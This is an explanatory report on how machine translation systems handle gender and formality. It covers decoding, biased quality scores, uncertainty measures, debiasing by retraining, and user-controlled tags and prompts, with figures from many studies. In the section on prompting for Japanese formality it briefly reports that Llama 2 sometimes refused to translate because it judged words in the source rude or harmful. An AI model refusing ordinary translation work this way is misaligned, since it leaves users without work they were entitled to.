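The most probable sentence may not have the most probable gender. Suppose a model gives 60% of its probability to feminine translations, divided equally among ten wordings, and 40% to masculine ones, divided equally among five. Each feminine sentence gets 6% and each masculine one 8%, so a system that picks the most probable sentence will write a masculine one, although feminine translations are more probable overall.

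Eikema and Aziz suggest an alternative, minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws several samples and returns the one most similar, on average, to the others. With 30 samples, its quality scores were about as good as beam search's overall. In the example above, it would probably choose a feminine sentence, because a feminine sentence would resemble more of the other samples. However, it would still choose the majority gender every time, so a 70% majority in the samples would become 100% of the output.

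In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) found that sampling produced 35% of the expected instances of "she" and 33% of "her" in translations from German to English. Beam search produced 4% and 2%. The gap probably overstates the effect of decoding, because the researchers gave the beam search model only a third of one pass through the training data so that both systems would have the same BLEU score.

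Their other comparison used fully trained models for both methods. Beam search shifted English output towards masculine pronouns, which were more common in the training data. In German output it shifted the balance towards *sie*, which is more common than *er* because it can mean "she", "they" or "you". So beam search favours whichever form is more frequent, not masculine forms in particular. In *First the Worst*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) later changed the search to produce candidate translations with more varied genders, without retraining the model.

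### The loss of rarer forms

Gender is one case of a wider loss of variety. Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, trained three types of system on about 1.5 million European Parliament sentence pairs per language pair. They then had each system translate the source side of its own training data, which should be the easiest test. The output was less varied than the original translations on all nine of their measures.

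The table shows what happened to the French words for a male and a female president. Most current systems use the Transformer design, and the other two designs are older.

| Text | *président* | *présidente* | Feminine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training translations | 93,774 | 1,490 | 1.6% |
| Transformer | 92,946 | 617 | 0.7% |
| Phrase-based system | 99,367 | 496 | 0.5% |
| LSTM | 95,272 | 291 | 0.3% |

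The Transformer kept the most feminine forms but still lost more than half of them. The counts include sentences in which the English specifies a woman, so some of the lost forms are errors rather than choices between correct translations. The study also doesn't separate the model's effect from that of decoding. *To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (2024) compares decoding methods and attributes the lower variety of machine translations to beam search, which favoured common sentence patterns in all three language pairs tested.

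### Information that disappears before the choice

Sometimes a system has to guess only because an earlier step, such as splitting a document into sentences, removed the answer. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) uses a Wikipedia sentence about the career of someone called Tymoshenko, who has worked as an academic. Italian needs a masculine or feminine word for "academic", and the previous sentence in the article shows which is right.

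Zaranis and colleagues had TowerInstruct (2024) translate sentences like this into six languages without the preceding sentence. They subtracted the matches with masculine reference translations from the matches with feminine ones, so a score of 0 would mean no lean either way. The average was −45.67, a strong lean towards the masculine, although the collection has equal numbers of men and women.

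Splitting documents into sentences probably also affects what a model learns. A human translator who saw the whole document may have chosen the feminine because of something elsewhere in the text, but the model is trained on the sentence pair without that context. It can learn only how often each gender appears in translations of such sentences. *Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes the result as "guessing" from the statistics of the training data.

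Translating through a third language can also remove information. Developers often have few texts that pair two languages such as Bulgarian and French, but many that pair each of them with English, so a system may translate into English first. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that Google Translate turned the Bulgarian *Щастлива съм* ("I am happy", said by a woman) into the masculine French *Je suis heureux*. It probably went through the English "I am happy", which doesn't mark gender. Translating through English would also remove the difference between *tu* and *vous*, since both become "you".

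*Gender Lost In Translation* (Cabrera and Niehues, 2023) compared bridge languages for translating between French and Italian, using 278 parallel sentences from TED talks in which the source always specified the gender. The models translated either through English, German or Spanish, or directly between French and Italian without having been trained on that pair.

The choice of bridge matters most when speakers describe themselves. "I felt alienated" doesn't show the speaker's gender in English, but Spanish requires *alienado* or *alienada*. "My dad felt alienated" shows his gender in all three languages. For sentences about the speaker, Cabrera and Niehues found that bridges with more gender marking preserved gender more fairly, and that translating through one even worked better than translating directly. M2M100 (2021) needs no bridge because it translates directly between any two of its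 100 languages.

### Quality scores that favour masculine forms

Developers also use automatic scores to select training texts and to choose among candidate translations. Many of these scores come from quality estimation, which rates a translation without comparing it with a human reference. If masculine forms get higher scores, selecting by those scores can add to the imbalance.

Zaranis and colleagues tested 11 quality estimation methods: seven dedicated models and four general language models prompted to score translations. They took English sentences that did not specify a person's gender and gave each method two human translations that differed only in gender. An unbiased method should score both the same. Most methods scored the masculine version significantly higher in almost all of the eight target languages. Most also scored gender-neutral translations below gendered ones.

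They then tested sentences where only one gender was correct. The table shows how often four of the methods failed to score the correct version higher, and how many times as common these errors were for women as for men.

| Method | Cue in the sentence: errors | Women ÷ men | Cue in the previous sentence: errors | Women ÷ men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 23 XXL (2023) | 7% | 0.87 | 14% | 2.20 |
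| xCOMET XXL (2024) | 8% | 1.32 | 20% | 4.97 |
| MetricX 23 XL (2023) | 12% | 1.19 | 22% | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 16% | 1.15 | 44% | 2.64 |

In the harder test, GPT-4o gave both versions the same score in 38% of cases, and these ties made up most of its errors. A method that often ties may look unbiased on ambiguous sentences only because it doesn't detect gender endings. Mistral 7B (2023) came close to equal scores for men and women on such sentences, but it tied in 85% of cases when the previous sentence gave the answer.

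To see how a biased score could affect training data, the researchers applied a typical quality threshold to CometKiwi 23 XXL's scores for Italian. The threshold kept 75% of the masculine translations and 63% of the feminine ones. This filter would raise a masculine share of 70% only to about 74%. But a small change can matter when the genders are nearly balanced. If 52% of the translations for an occupation were feminine, the filter would leave a masculine majority of about 52%, and a system that always picks the most likely form would switch from all feminine to all masculine.

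The bias had a smaller and less consistent effect when the scores were used to choose among candidates. Zaranis and colleagues had TowerInstruct produce 50 candidates per sentence and used a quality score to pick one. With CometKiwi 22, the lean towards the masculine grew from −45.67 to −46.84. With CometKiwi 23 XXL, it shrank to −43.47, even though this method preferred masculine versions more strongly when scoring the human translations. So most of the imbalance was there before the scoring, and a method's bias on matched pairs doesn't reliably predict its effect on a system's output. *FairQE* is a more recent attempt to reduce the bias in the scores.

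### Do the probabilities show that the model is guessing?

Even if a system outputs only one form, it might have given another nearly the same probability. A developer could use these probabilities to decide when to show an alternative. This works only if the model spreads probability more evenly between the forms when the source leaves the gender open.

Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, set three requirements for an unbiased model:

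- When the source specifies a gender, the model should find the correct translation less surprising than the incorrect one.
- Cues such as occupational stereotypes should not change how uncertain it is.
- It should be more uncertain when the gender is ambiguous than when it is clear.

The March 2026 version, described earlier, drops the requirement about cues and adds Tower+ 9B (2025). The main test uses WinoMT sentences with "he", "she" or "they", translated into Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian.

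The researchers' main measure of uncertainty is broader than the gender entropy described earlier, because it considers how similar the 128 sampled translations of a sentence are in meaning. The surprisal of a translation y is high when it differs from most of the others, and the entropy H is the average surprisal:

I(y) = −log (average similarity between y and the sampled translations)

H = average of I(y) over the samples

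To check the first requirement, they compared the surprisal of human translations with the correct and incorrect gender:

ΔI = [I(correct) − I(incorrect)] ÷ average of the two

A negative ΔI means that the correct version is less surprising to the model. Across the models and languages, lower values went with higher gender accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.84). The plain probability of each translation showed no such relationship. ΔI also did not correlate with accuracy on a second collection, mGeNTE, which has natural sentences without deliberate stereotypes.

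For the third requirement, they compared the entropy of clear and ambiguous sentences:

ΔH = [H(clear) − H(ambiguous)] ÷ average of the two

ΔH is the average entropy for the sentences that specify a gender minus the entropy for the sentence that leaves it open. It should be negative, because a model should be less certain when the gender is open. For "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair", OPUS-MT's entropy for Spanish was 1.64. It was 0.75 with "he" in place of "she" and 0.74 with "they". The two gendered sentences average about 1.20, which makes ΔH about +0.47. The model was least certain with "she", even though the pronoun specifies the mechanic's gender, and about as certain with "they" as with "he".

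With "she", 43 of the 128 sampled Spanish translations had a female mechanic. With "they", every sampled translation in all four languages had a male one. The model may still have given the feminine some probability, because the researchers report a sampling cutoff of 0.2, which in the usual form of their method would exclude any next word with a probability below 20%.

The 2025 version also measured the effect of cues, by dividing a sentence's entropy by the average for its "he", "she" and "they" versions:

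normalised H = H(sentence) ÷ average H of the three versions

For the mechanic, the entropy is 0.72 with "he", 1.57 with "she" and 0.71 with "they". Across the whole test, masculine cues generally made the translations more uniform and feminine cues made them more varied. Adding a name such as "Anne" also affected the entropy, even though the pronoun already settled the gender.

The next table gives each model's gender accuracy on the clear sentences, followed by ΔH. The ΔH values are recalculated with the formula from the published entropies, because the paper's own column gives differences for Tower+ without the formula's division (for French, for example, −0.74 instead of −0.24).

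| Model | Spanish | French | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT (2020) | 68%, +0.09 | 64%, +0.22 | 45%, −0.10 | 49%, −0.07 |
| OPUS-MT, debiased | 68%, +0.09 | 65%, +0.11 | 46%, −0.08 | 48%, +0.08 |
| M2M100 (2021) | 71%, +0.21 | 62%, +0.15 | 48%, −0.11 | 48%, −0.22 |
| Tower+ 9B (2025) | 87%, −0.09 | 76%, −0.24 | 58%, −0.16 | 51%, −0.14 |

Good accuracy on clear sentences did not guarantee suitable uncertainty on ambiguous ones. The older models were more accurate in Spanish and French than in Ukrainian and Russian, but in Spanish and French they were more certain about ambiguous sentences than clear ones, when they should have been less certain. In Ukrainian and Russian their accuracy was poor, but all of them were less certain about ambiguous sentences (negative ΔH), except the debiased OPUS-MT in Russian.

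Tower+ did better on both measures, with the highest accuracy and a negative ΔH in every language. It also had a negative ΔH in all four languages of mGeNTE (Spanish, German, Italian and Greek), though the differences were mostly small. These results are encouraging, but they come from only one model. The entropy also includes variation unrelated to gender. For example, "they" can refer to several people, so some of the extra variation may come from different readings of the pronoun.

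### What debiasing did to the uncertainty

The debiased version of OPUS-MT uses hard debiasing, which changes the model's internal representations of occupation words so that "mechanic", for instance, is no longer closer to one gender than the other. Staliūnaitė and colleagues applied it to occupations that the model stores as a single unit. Accuracy on clear sentences changed by less than one point in every language.

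Debiasing improved ΔH in French, barely changed it in Spanish and Ukrainian, and made it worse in Russian. Even the French improvement is doubtful. The entropy of ambiguous French sentences fell from 1.43 to 1.08, so the model's translations of them became less varied when they should have become more varied. ΔH improved only because the entropy of the clear sentences fell further.

In Ukrainian, debiasing replaced one default with another when the model translated "mechanic". When the source used "she", feminine translations rose from 72 of 128 to all 128, as a developer would want. But when it used "they", the translations went from all masculine to all feminine. This would look like progress if we counted only masculine forms, but the entropy measure shows that the model still produced only one gender where either was right.

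Strong defaults make confidence warnings less useful. *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages* (Sible and Chiang, 2025) describes an English-to-German translator that highlights source words when small changes to their internal representation would strongly affect the probability of the output. The user can then replace a highlighted word with a suggested alternative. The tool is designed to detect mistranslations rather than ambiguity, and its best F1 score was 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed errors and false alarms. A similar warning for gender would miss many of the worst cases, because a model with a strong default can assign a high probability to a gender that the source doesn't specify.

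## Can retraining change the gender default?

If a system writes masculine forms because its training texts contain more of them, an obvious remedy is to balance the texts. Researchers have tried altering the training data and fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a finished system.

### Adding gender-swapped copies

Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each gendered sentence with the gender reversed. In English, a program can turn "he is an engineer" into "she is an engineer" with little more than a list of word pairs. But in Spanish, articles and adjectives have to agree with the noun. Changing only the noun in *el ingeniero experto* ("the skilled engineer") gives the ungrammatical *el ingeniera experto* instead of *la ingeniera experta*.

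Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, automated the full change in four steps:

1. A parser works out the grammar of the sentence and the dictionary form of each word.
2. The program changes the gender of one noun.
3. A statistical model of agreement infers which other words must change.
4. Another model produces the new word forms.

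On sentences that native speakers had converted by hand, the program produced the right form for about 90% of Spanish words and 87% of Hebrew ones, including words that needed no change. It missed about a quarter of the necessary changes in Spanish and more than a third in Hebrew. It made mistakes in phrases like *un ingeniero y escritor* ("an engineer and writer"), where it could make "engineer" feminine and leave "writer" masculine because it couldn't detect that both words referred to the same person.

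Zmigrod's team tested the method on language models, where it reduced a measure of stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average across four languages. The method is harder to apply to translation, because a person's gender has to be changed in both the source and the target text.

In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne (2020) swapped the gendered words in English sentences and had their existing system translate the result. Fine-tuning on the original and swapped sentences together brought small gains in German and Spanish and a loss in Hebrew. A likely reason is that the system produced its own training translations, so they carried its gender defaults. When the researchers fine-tuned it on its translations of the unswapped sentences alone, its ratio of masculine to feminine forms rose from 3.4 to 3.9 in German and from 2.2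 to 3.0 in Hebrew, though it fell in Spanish.

### Fine-tuning on 388 sentences

Saunders and Byrne got better results with a much smaller collection. They wrote two sentences for each of 194 occupations, on the pattern "The engineer finished his work" and "The engineer finished her work", and paired them with checked translations. Fine-tuning took minutes on one graphics processor.

The danger is catastrophic forgetting. A system that sees only "The … finished … work" soon gets worse at translating everything else. The researchers tried two safeguards. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

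new loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ,old)²

Here θⱼ is one of the model's parameters, Fⱼ estimates how much that parameter mattered to the original training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Parameters that matter for general translation therefore move less.

The other safeguard, lattice rescoring, keeps the original system's translation and lets the fine-tuned model change only the gender of its words. Given *der Arzt*, a program lists the combinations of *der* or *die* with *Arzt* or *Ärztin*, and the fine-tuned model picks the most probable one.

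The table gives accuracy on WinoMT, followed by the BLEU score on ordinary text.

| System (2020) | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1%, 42.7 | 49.6%, 27.8 | 51.3%, 23.8 |
| Original and swapped sentences | 64.0%, 42.5 | 52.8%, 27.7 | 48.3%, 23.8 |
| 388 sentences, no safeguard | 85.3%, 36.5 | 72.4%, 25.3 | 72.6%, 22.5 |
| 388 sentences, weight consolidation | 74.2%, 42.2 | 67.8%, 27.2 | 65.2%, 23.3 |
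| 388 sentences, rescoring | 81.7%, 42.5 | 68.4%, 27.7 | 63.8%, 23.6 |

Rescoring kept most of the gain in German and Spanish with almost no loss of general quality. It also worked on other companies' output, raising the score of Google's 2019 German translations from 59.4% to 80.0%. Other researchers limited forgetting by mixing ordinary sentences into the fine-tuning data, according to the survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021). In *The practical ethics of bias reduction in machine translation* (2021), Tomalin, Byrne and colleagues argued on ethical grounds for adapting a trained system rather than debiasing its data.

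In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", "she" is the developer, and the designer's gender is open. A follow-up study by Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, also checked the second person's gender, which WinoMT does not score. After fine-tuning and rescoring, that person's gender matched the pronoun more often, by 27.4 percentage points in German and 29.7 in Spanish. Part of the model's apparent skill with pronouns came from giving both people the pronoun's gender, without evidence for the second. The 388 fine-tuning sentences had only one person each, so nothing in them discouraged this.

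The researchers then wrote training sentences with two people of different genders and a gender tag after each occupation. When the test sentences carried correct tags, accuracy was 77.4% in German and 80.6% in Spanish, with almost no effect on the gender given to the other person. Without tags, accuracy fell to 57.5% and 47.9%, slightly below the original system. The model had learned to follow tags but had not improved at using pronouns.

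These systems are long out of date, but the episode is a good reason to check whether the tests behind later results include people whose gender the source leaves open.

### Teaching a model to write "one"

*Translate With Care*, published in July 2025, uses 3,950 items to test translation into English from Persian, Turkish, Finnish, Indonesian, Estonian and Azerbaijani, whose pronouns don't show gender. GPT-4 drafted most of the English sentences, and people wrote 514. Google Translate then translated the sentences into the six languages, and native speakers corrected the results.

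Each item introduces a man and a woman and then uses a pronoun for one of them. In about 40% of the items, a reader can tell which one by common sense. For example, if Isabella loves sports and Ali loves music, the one who wants to be a professional athlete is presumably "she". The other items are ambiguous, such as the Turkish for "Sally and Adam are rivals. He/she runs faster." The expected English for the second sentence is "One runs faster."

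The researchers fine-tuned mBART-50, a translation model from 2020, on 1,810 items, each in three reworded versions. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six languages. The unresolvable items are split into two groups, depending on whether a stereotype might influence the system's choice.

| System | Resolvable | Unresolvable, stereotype | Unresolvable, no stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 87.6% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
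| Google Translate (2025 study) | 57.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| mBART-50 (2020) | 42.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| mBART-50, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 93.4% | 91.9% |

Overall, the fine-tuned model scored 87.6% and GPT-4 scored 35.4%, but most of the gap comes from a convention that only the fine-tuned model had learned. GPT-4 used "they" in about one in seven unresolvable items, and this counted as wrong on the grounds that readers would take it to mean both people. GPT-4 scored higher on the items with a definite answer.

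Still, GPT-4 guessed a gender for most of the stereotype group, writing "he" 62% of the time and "she" 18%. Across the full dataset, it chose "he" more than four times as often as "she" in sentences about leadership, and one and a half times as often in sentences about traits such as kindness. After fine-tuning, mBART-50 used "he" in 3% of the stereotype items and "she" in 2%.

The fine-tuning examples were in Turkish, Persian and Indonesian, but the model did about as well in Finnish and Estonian, so it had learned something more general than a set of phrases. It also got much better at the resolvable items, which matters more for ordinary use.

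After retraining, mBART-50's quality on general text fell in all six languages on COMET, a learned score that compares a translation with the source and a human reference. The model also wrote "one" in about 4% of the resolvable items. "One runs faster" is stiff but correct after a sentence about two rivals. "One" doesn't work when the text mentions a single person, so "One is a doctor" is not a translation of *o bir doktor*. Every item in the dataset has two candidates, so the test can't show what the model would do with only one.

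### Tags and corrections in Ukrainian

Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica (2026), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models*, compared retraining two older translation models, OPUS-MT and mBART-50, with editing their output afterwards. For the retraining, they fine-tuned each model on 1,287 sentences about occupations, each tagged female, male or neutral. For the editing, they left the models unchanged and had Lapa, a Ukrainian language model from 2025, edit each translation, with an instruction stating which gender the occupation should have.

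The test put 81 occupations into ten sentence patterns. Two used the name Anne, two used Tom, and six, such as "I am a nice …", left gender open. The table combines the published results for each group. For the open sentences, it shows how often the output used the masculine form. The main scoring counted this form as correct because masculine is the conventional default in Ukrainian.

| System | Anne: feminine | Tom: masculine | Open: masculine |
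|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 25% | 91% | 88% |
| OPUS-MT, tagged | 12% | 94% | 93% |
| OPUS-MT, corrected by Lapa | 69% | 94% | 86% |
| mBART-50 | 50% | 94% | 88% |
| mBART-50, tagged | 4% | 98% | 95% |
| mBART-50, corrected by Lapa | 77% | 97% | 87% |

Tagging strengthened the masculine default. For "Anne is an experienced …", the tagged mBART-50 never produced a correct feminine translation. Ivanovs and colleagues suggest that the training set was too small and that the tags conflicted with what the models had already learned. Size alone probably doesn't explain the result, since 388 sentences were enough for Saunders and Byrne. Their sentences were evenly split between men and women, which may matter more than size.

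The overall scores do not show the failure. OPUS-MT's overall accuracy rose from 76.4% to 77.6% with tagging, because gains on Tom and the open sentences outweighed the losses on Anne. Its COMET score rose slightly too. Learned quality scores may be poor at detecting this kind of damage, since *FairQE* also found that quality estimation models score masculine forms higher.

Correcting the translations with Lapa helped a great deal, but women in stereotypically male occupations still got the right form only 53% of the time with OPUS-MT and 63% with mBART-50. In some sentences, the adjective became feminine while the noun stayed masculine. Lapa received the correct gender along with the sentence, so it was closer to a rewriter than to a better-trained translator. It barely changed the default in sentences that leave gender open.

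### Did men lose what women gained?

Retraining can sometimes change the gender default. In the comparison by Manna and colleagues, instruction tuning raised accuracy for women but lowered it for men. In the Ukrainian study, correction raised the results for Anne by 43 points with OPUS-MT and 27 with mBART-50, and those for Tom by about 3 points. This difference makes sense because a model that only becomes more likely to write feminine forms will use some of them for men, while an editor with the right gender in its instructions is less likely to.

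Saunders and Byrne didn't report separate accuracy for men and women, but their German model trained without safeguards produced slightly more feminine forms than masculine on a balanced test. Correcting a default can therefore push it too far the other way, as hard debiasing did with the Ukrainian translation of "mechanic".

### What a corrected default would mean

Saunders and Byrne give "The doctor had been busy" as a sentence that their method doesn't address. Training can teach a system to use gender cues in the source, but this sentence has none, so the input is the same whether the doctor is a man or a woman. If a system always gives the same translation for the same input, and that translation states a gender, it will be wrong for one of them however the system was trained. Choosing a gender at random only changes who gets the wrong form and how often.

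Supplying the missing fact helps without retraining. Merx and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-3-27B (2025) on sentences that needed outside context to determine gender. Its gender accuracy was 47.0% without help, 67.5% with the surrounding paragraph and 72.9% with an explicit instruction.

When nobody supplies the fact, developers still have to decide what the default should be. Suppose that 40% of the doctors in the texts are women. Each policy distributes the errors differently:

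| Default for "the doctor" | Wrong if a woman | Wrong if a man | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Equal shares, at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Occupational shares, at random | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| No gender stated | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Using masculine and feminine forms equally often treats men and women alike, but in this example it produces more errors than the masculine default. It also makes the choice in each translation random, so the same doctor could be a woman in one sentence and a man in the next unless the system keeps track of its choice.

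Using occupational shares has a similar problem, and it also requires deciding whose occupations to count. Farkas and Németh compared Google Translate with an "optimal" unbiased translator, but they needed several versions of it, which could follow employment in the source language's country, employment in the target language's country, or public perceptions of the job. These versions can give different genders for the same sentence, and none of them can be used to determine the gender of the particular doctor.

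Either kind of share would also require a change in decoding, which would otherwise turn a 60–40 split back into all masculine.

Another position is that the masculine needs no correction where grammar treats it as the general form. The Ukrainian scoring is based on this position for sentences that leave gender open. But a reader can't tell from *der Arzt* alone whether the masculine is a convention or means that the doctor is a man.

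Stating no gender is the only policy in the table that avoids the error for everyone. Prates and colleagues call it a valid aim where the target language allows it, as English does. It is much harder in Ukrainian, where a singular noun for a person normally has to be masculine or feminine.

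## Can the user state the choice in advance?

The person who wants a translation often knows whether "the doctor" is a woman or "you" is a friend, which retraining cannot teach the system. Attribute control lets that person tell the system, through a tag, a menu setting or an instruction in ordinary words. Researchers proposed politeness settings for rule-based systems in the 1990s, before neural translation, and the commercial translator SYSTRAN offered them by 2004.

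### Adding a tag to the source

A neural system has to learn from examples what a setting means. In *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) taught an English-to-German system by adding a tag to the end of the English sentence during training. Their tags were the letters T and V in angle brackets, which this example replaces with words:

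| English with tag | German |
|---|---|
| Call me back. [familiar] | Ruf mich zurück. |
| Call me back. [polite] | Rufen Sie mich zurück. |

The researchers had 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles. A program searched the German side for pronouns and imperative verbs and labelled 0.48 million sentences polite and 1.09 million familiar. The researchers tagged only half of the labelled sentences, so that the system would also work without a tag. They also put random tags on half of the neutral sentences, which taught the system to ignore the tag when the German didn't need a form of address.

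They tested the system on 2,000 subtitles containing "you":

| Tag | Polite | Familiar | Neutral | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 351 | 1,471 | 178 | 20.7 |
| Always polite | 1,728 | 64 | 208 | 17.9 |
| Always familiar | 28 | 1,831 | 141 | 20.2 |
| Same level as the human translation | 567 | 1,272 | 161 | 23.9 |

The tag worked in most sentences. In some of the exceptions, the wording strongly suggested a different level of politeness. Even with the polite tag, the system translated "You foolish boy" as *Du dummer Junge*, and a German speaker would be unlikely to use *Sie* there. Tagging each sentence to match its human translation raised BLEU by 3.2 points. The score fell by 2.8 points when every sentence was tagged as polite, because only a minority of the human translations were polite.

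In *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way applied the same idea to the speaker's gender, which a translator needs to know for sentences such as "I am happy". They compiled texts with information about the speaker for 20 language pairs and found that adding the gender significantly improved translation quality for some pairs. However, in the speech test by Bentivogli and colleagues, even the system with a gender tag produced the correct feminine form less than half the time.

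### Paired translations and matched accuracy

Labelling by rule takes little effort, but it requires a good set of rules for each language. For *CoCoA-MT*, Nădejde, Currey and colleagues (2022) instead had professional translators write a formal version of each sentence and then edit it into an informal one, changing as little as possible. The translators also marked the words that show the level of formality. The English sentences come from chats, phone calls and call centres, and the target languages are German, Spanish, French, Italian, Hindi and Japanese. Each language has 600 test sentences and 400 training sentences, except Japanese, which has 1,000 for training.

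Matched accuracy, the score behind the Gemma politeness figures earlier, comes from this work. A translation counts as formal only if it contains a marked formal phrase and no marked informal one, and the reverse applies to informal translations. The formula is:

matched accuracy for formal requests = translations labelled formal ÷ (translations labelled formal + translations labelled informal)

Suppose a system is asked for 100 formal translations, and the program labels 60 formal, 15 informal and 25 neither. The score leaves out the last 25, so it is 60 ÷ 75 = 80%. A system that gives the same translations whichever level is requested averages exactly 50% across formal and informal requests.

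The "neither" group can include good translations. For "Do you like Legos?", the marked German phrases are *Mögen Sie* and *Magst du*. *Gefallen Ihnen Legos?* is also polite, but it falls into the "neither" group because it contains neither phrase. When Nădejde and colleagues compared the program with human labels, its labels were right about 90% of the time, but it found only 64% of the formal and informal translations. For Japanese, the figures were 70% and 49%.

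To build a system that users could control, the researchers fine-tuned a general translation model for each language on the paired sentences, with a tag at the start of each source sentence. They repeated the pairs five times and mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text to protect general quality. The table shows matched accuracy for each requested level. The training data included chats and phone calls but no call-centre conversations.

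| Target language (2022 models) | Chats and calls: formal | Chats and calls: informal | Call centres: formal | Call centres: informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 89.2% | 82.2% | 97.8% | 45.0% |
| Spanish | 61.8% | 80.4% | 89.1% | 47.8% |
| French | 76.4% | 61.9% | 98.3% | 13.4% |
| Italian | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Hindi | 93.7% | 70.1% | 96.3% | 36.7% |
| Japanese | 84.8% | 84.4% | 68.8% | 83.2% |
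| Average | 84.1% | 79.5% | 91.4% | 53.8% |

Overall accuracy was 82% on the familiar kinds of text and 73% on call centres, where results differed widely between formal and informal requests. Requests for formal French succeeded 98.3% of the time in call centres, but this is hardly evidence of control, because without a tag the model was already formal in every translation that the program could score. Requests for informal French succeeded only 13.4% of the time. Italian provides better evidence of control, because the tag raised the formal share in call centres from 6.4% to 98.5%.

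Careful labels mattered more than the number of examples. For German, accuracy over all three kinds of text was 80.4% with the 400 paired sentences, compared with 57.6% with 800 sentences labelled by rule and 57.7% with 4,000. For Japanese, the rule-labelled sentences gave about 50%, which means no control.

Training for politeness also slightly changed how the Spanish model handled gender. "Did you play with Legos growing up?" becomes *¿De pequeño jugaba…?* for a man and *¿De pequeña jugaba…?* for a woman. Accuracy on WinoMT fell from 59.5% to 57.7% when the training translations used only masculine forms for such sentences, and rose to 60.0% when they used feminine forms.

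### Languages without labelled examples

Two competitions at the IWSLT conference tested whether formality control could extend to languages with no labelled training data. In 2022, the *Special Task on Formality Control for Spoken Language Translation* provided labelled examples for German, Spanish, Hindi and Japanese, but only test data for Italian and Russian. The 2023 competition provided labelled examples for Korean and Vietnamese, but only test data for European Portuguese and Russian.

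*Controlling Formality in Low-Resource NMT with Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes an entry that averaged 93.5% accuracy for German and Spanish using only the permitted data, and 99.5% with outside resources. For languages without formality labels, the team transferred labels from the other languages through English. IWSLT concluded from the 2022 results that formality was still difficult to control in languages without labels and in those with many ways of marking it.

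The 2023 results for European Portuguese show the same weakness as the French call centres. Entries scored 90% to 100% on formal requests but 58% to 100% on informal ones. One possible reason is that most of the training data is Brazilian, and casual Brazilian speech uses forms that count as polite in Portugal. The entries included production systems from the translation company AppTek, trained with tags for "formal", "informal" and "no style". These systems also produced many formal Portuguese translations on informal requests, so a formality setting in a commercial system may not always work as labelled.

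A system can also produce the requested level of formality but translate badly. One 2023 baseline prompted XGLM-7.5B, a language model from 2021, with 16 example translations. For informal Korean, its matched accuracy was 97.6%, compared with 80.4% for a fine-tuned translation model. But its COMET score for translation quality was only 0.17, compared with 0.51 for the fine-tuned model.

### Asking a language model in words

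With a general language model, the user can write "translate this into formal Japanese". *Towards better evaluation for Formality-Controlled English-Japanese Machine Translation* (Marrese-Taylor, Wang and Matsuo, 2023) tests how well this works. Besides the plain and polite forms described earlier, Japanese has respectful language, which raises the listener, and humble language, which lowers the speaker. The verb "eat" becomes *meshiagaru* when the listener is eating and *itadaku* when the speaker is.

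The researchers asked for a formal and an informal translation of each of 594 CoCoA-MT sentences. They trained a classifier to distinguish informal, polite and formal Japanese, counting both respectful and humble language as formal. The table shows how often the output had the requested formality, with polite language accepted for formal requests. It also shows how often a program could extract a translation from the response.

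| Model | Requested level | Usable response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (early 2023) | 91% | 98.9% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 90% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B (2023) | 63% | 55.4% |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 54% | 74.8% |
| M2M100 1.2B (2021) | 49% | 100% |
| NLLB-200 600M (2022) | 48% | 100% |

The last two are dedicated translation models. The researchers put "formal" or "informal" in brackets before the source, but this had no effect because the models had never learned what the tag meant. Llama 2 often ignored the expected response format and sometimes refused to translate because it treated words in the source as rude or harmful.

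Matched accuracy covered only 18% to 30% of the translations in this study, so the classifier's results are much more complete. But the prompts specified only "formal" or "informal", so the results don't show whether the models could produce respectful or humble language on request, or use each for the right person.

### Describing the situation

A user who doesn't know Japanese may not know which level of formality to ask for, but can usually say who is talking to whom. Merx and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of request on Gemma-3-27B, using CoCoA-MT sentences in eight languages. Matched accuracy averaged 95.0% when the prompt named the level and 93.1% when it only described the situation. The second figure is somewhat favourable, because the researchers replaced one scenario after seeing that it didn't imply formal language in every country.

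More detail did not always help. A third kind of prompt, which specified the level, audience and type of text, averaged 88.4%, with scores below 80% in French, Hindi and Japanese.

Human translators call a description of audience and purpose a translation brief. Earlier, Gemma translated "I am glad that you agree" with *vous*, although the message was between friends. With a brief describing a sarcastic chat between two female friends, it wrote *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement*. This has the right pronoun and no adjective showing the speaker's gender, but it adds *Ah* and *finalement* ("after all"), which are not in the English.

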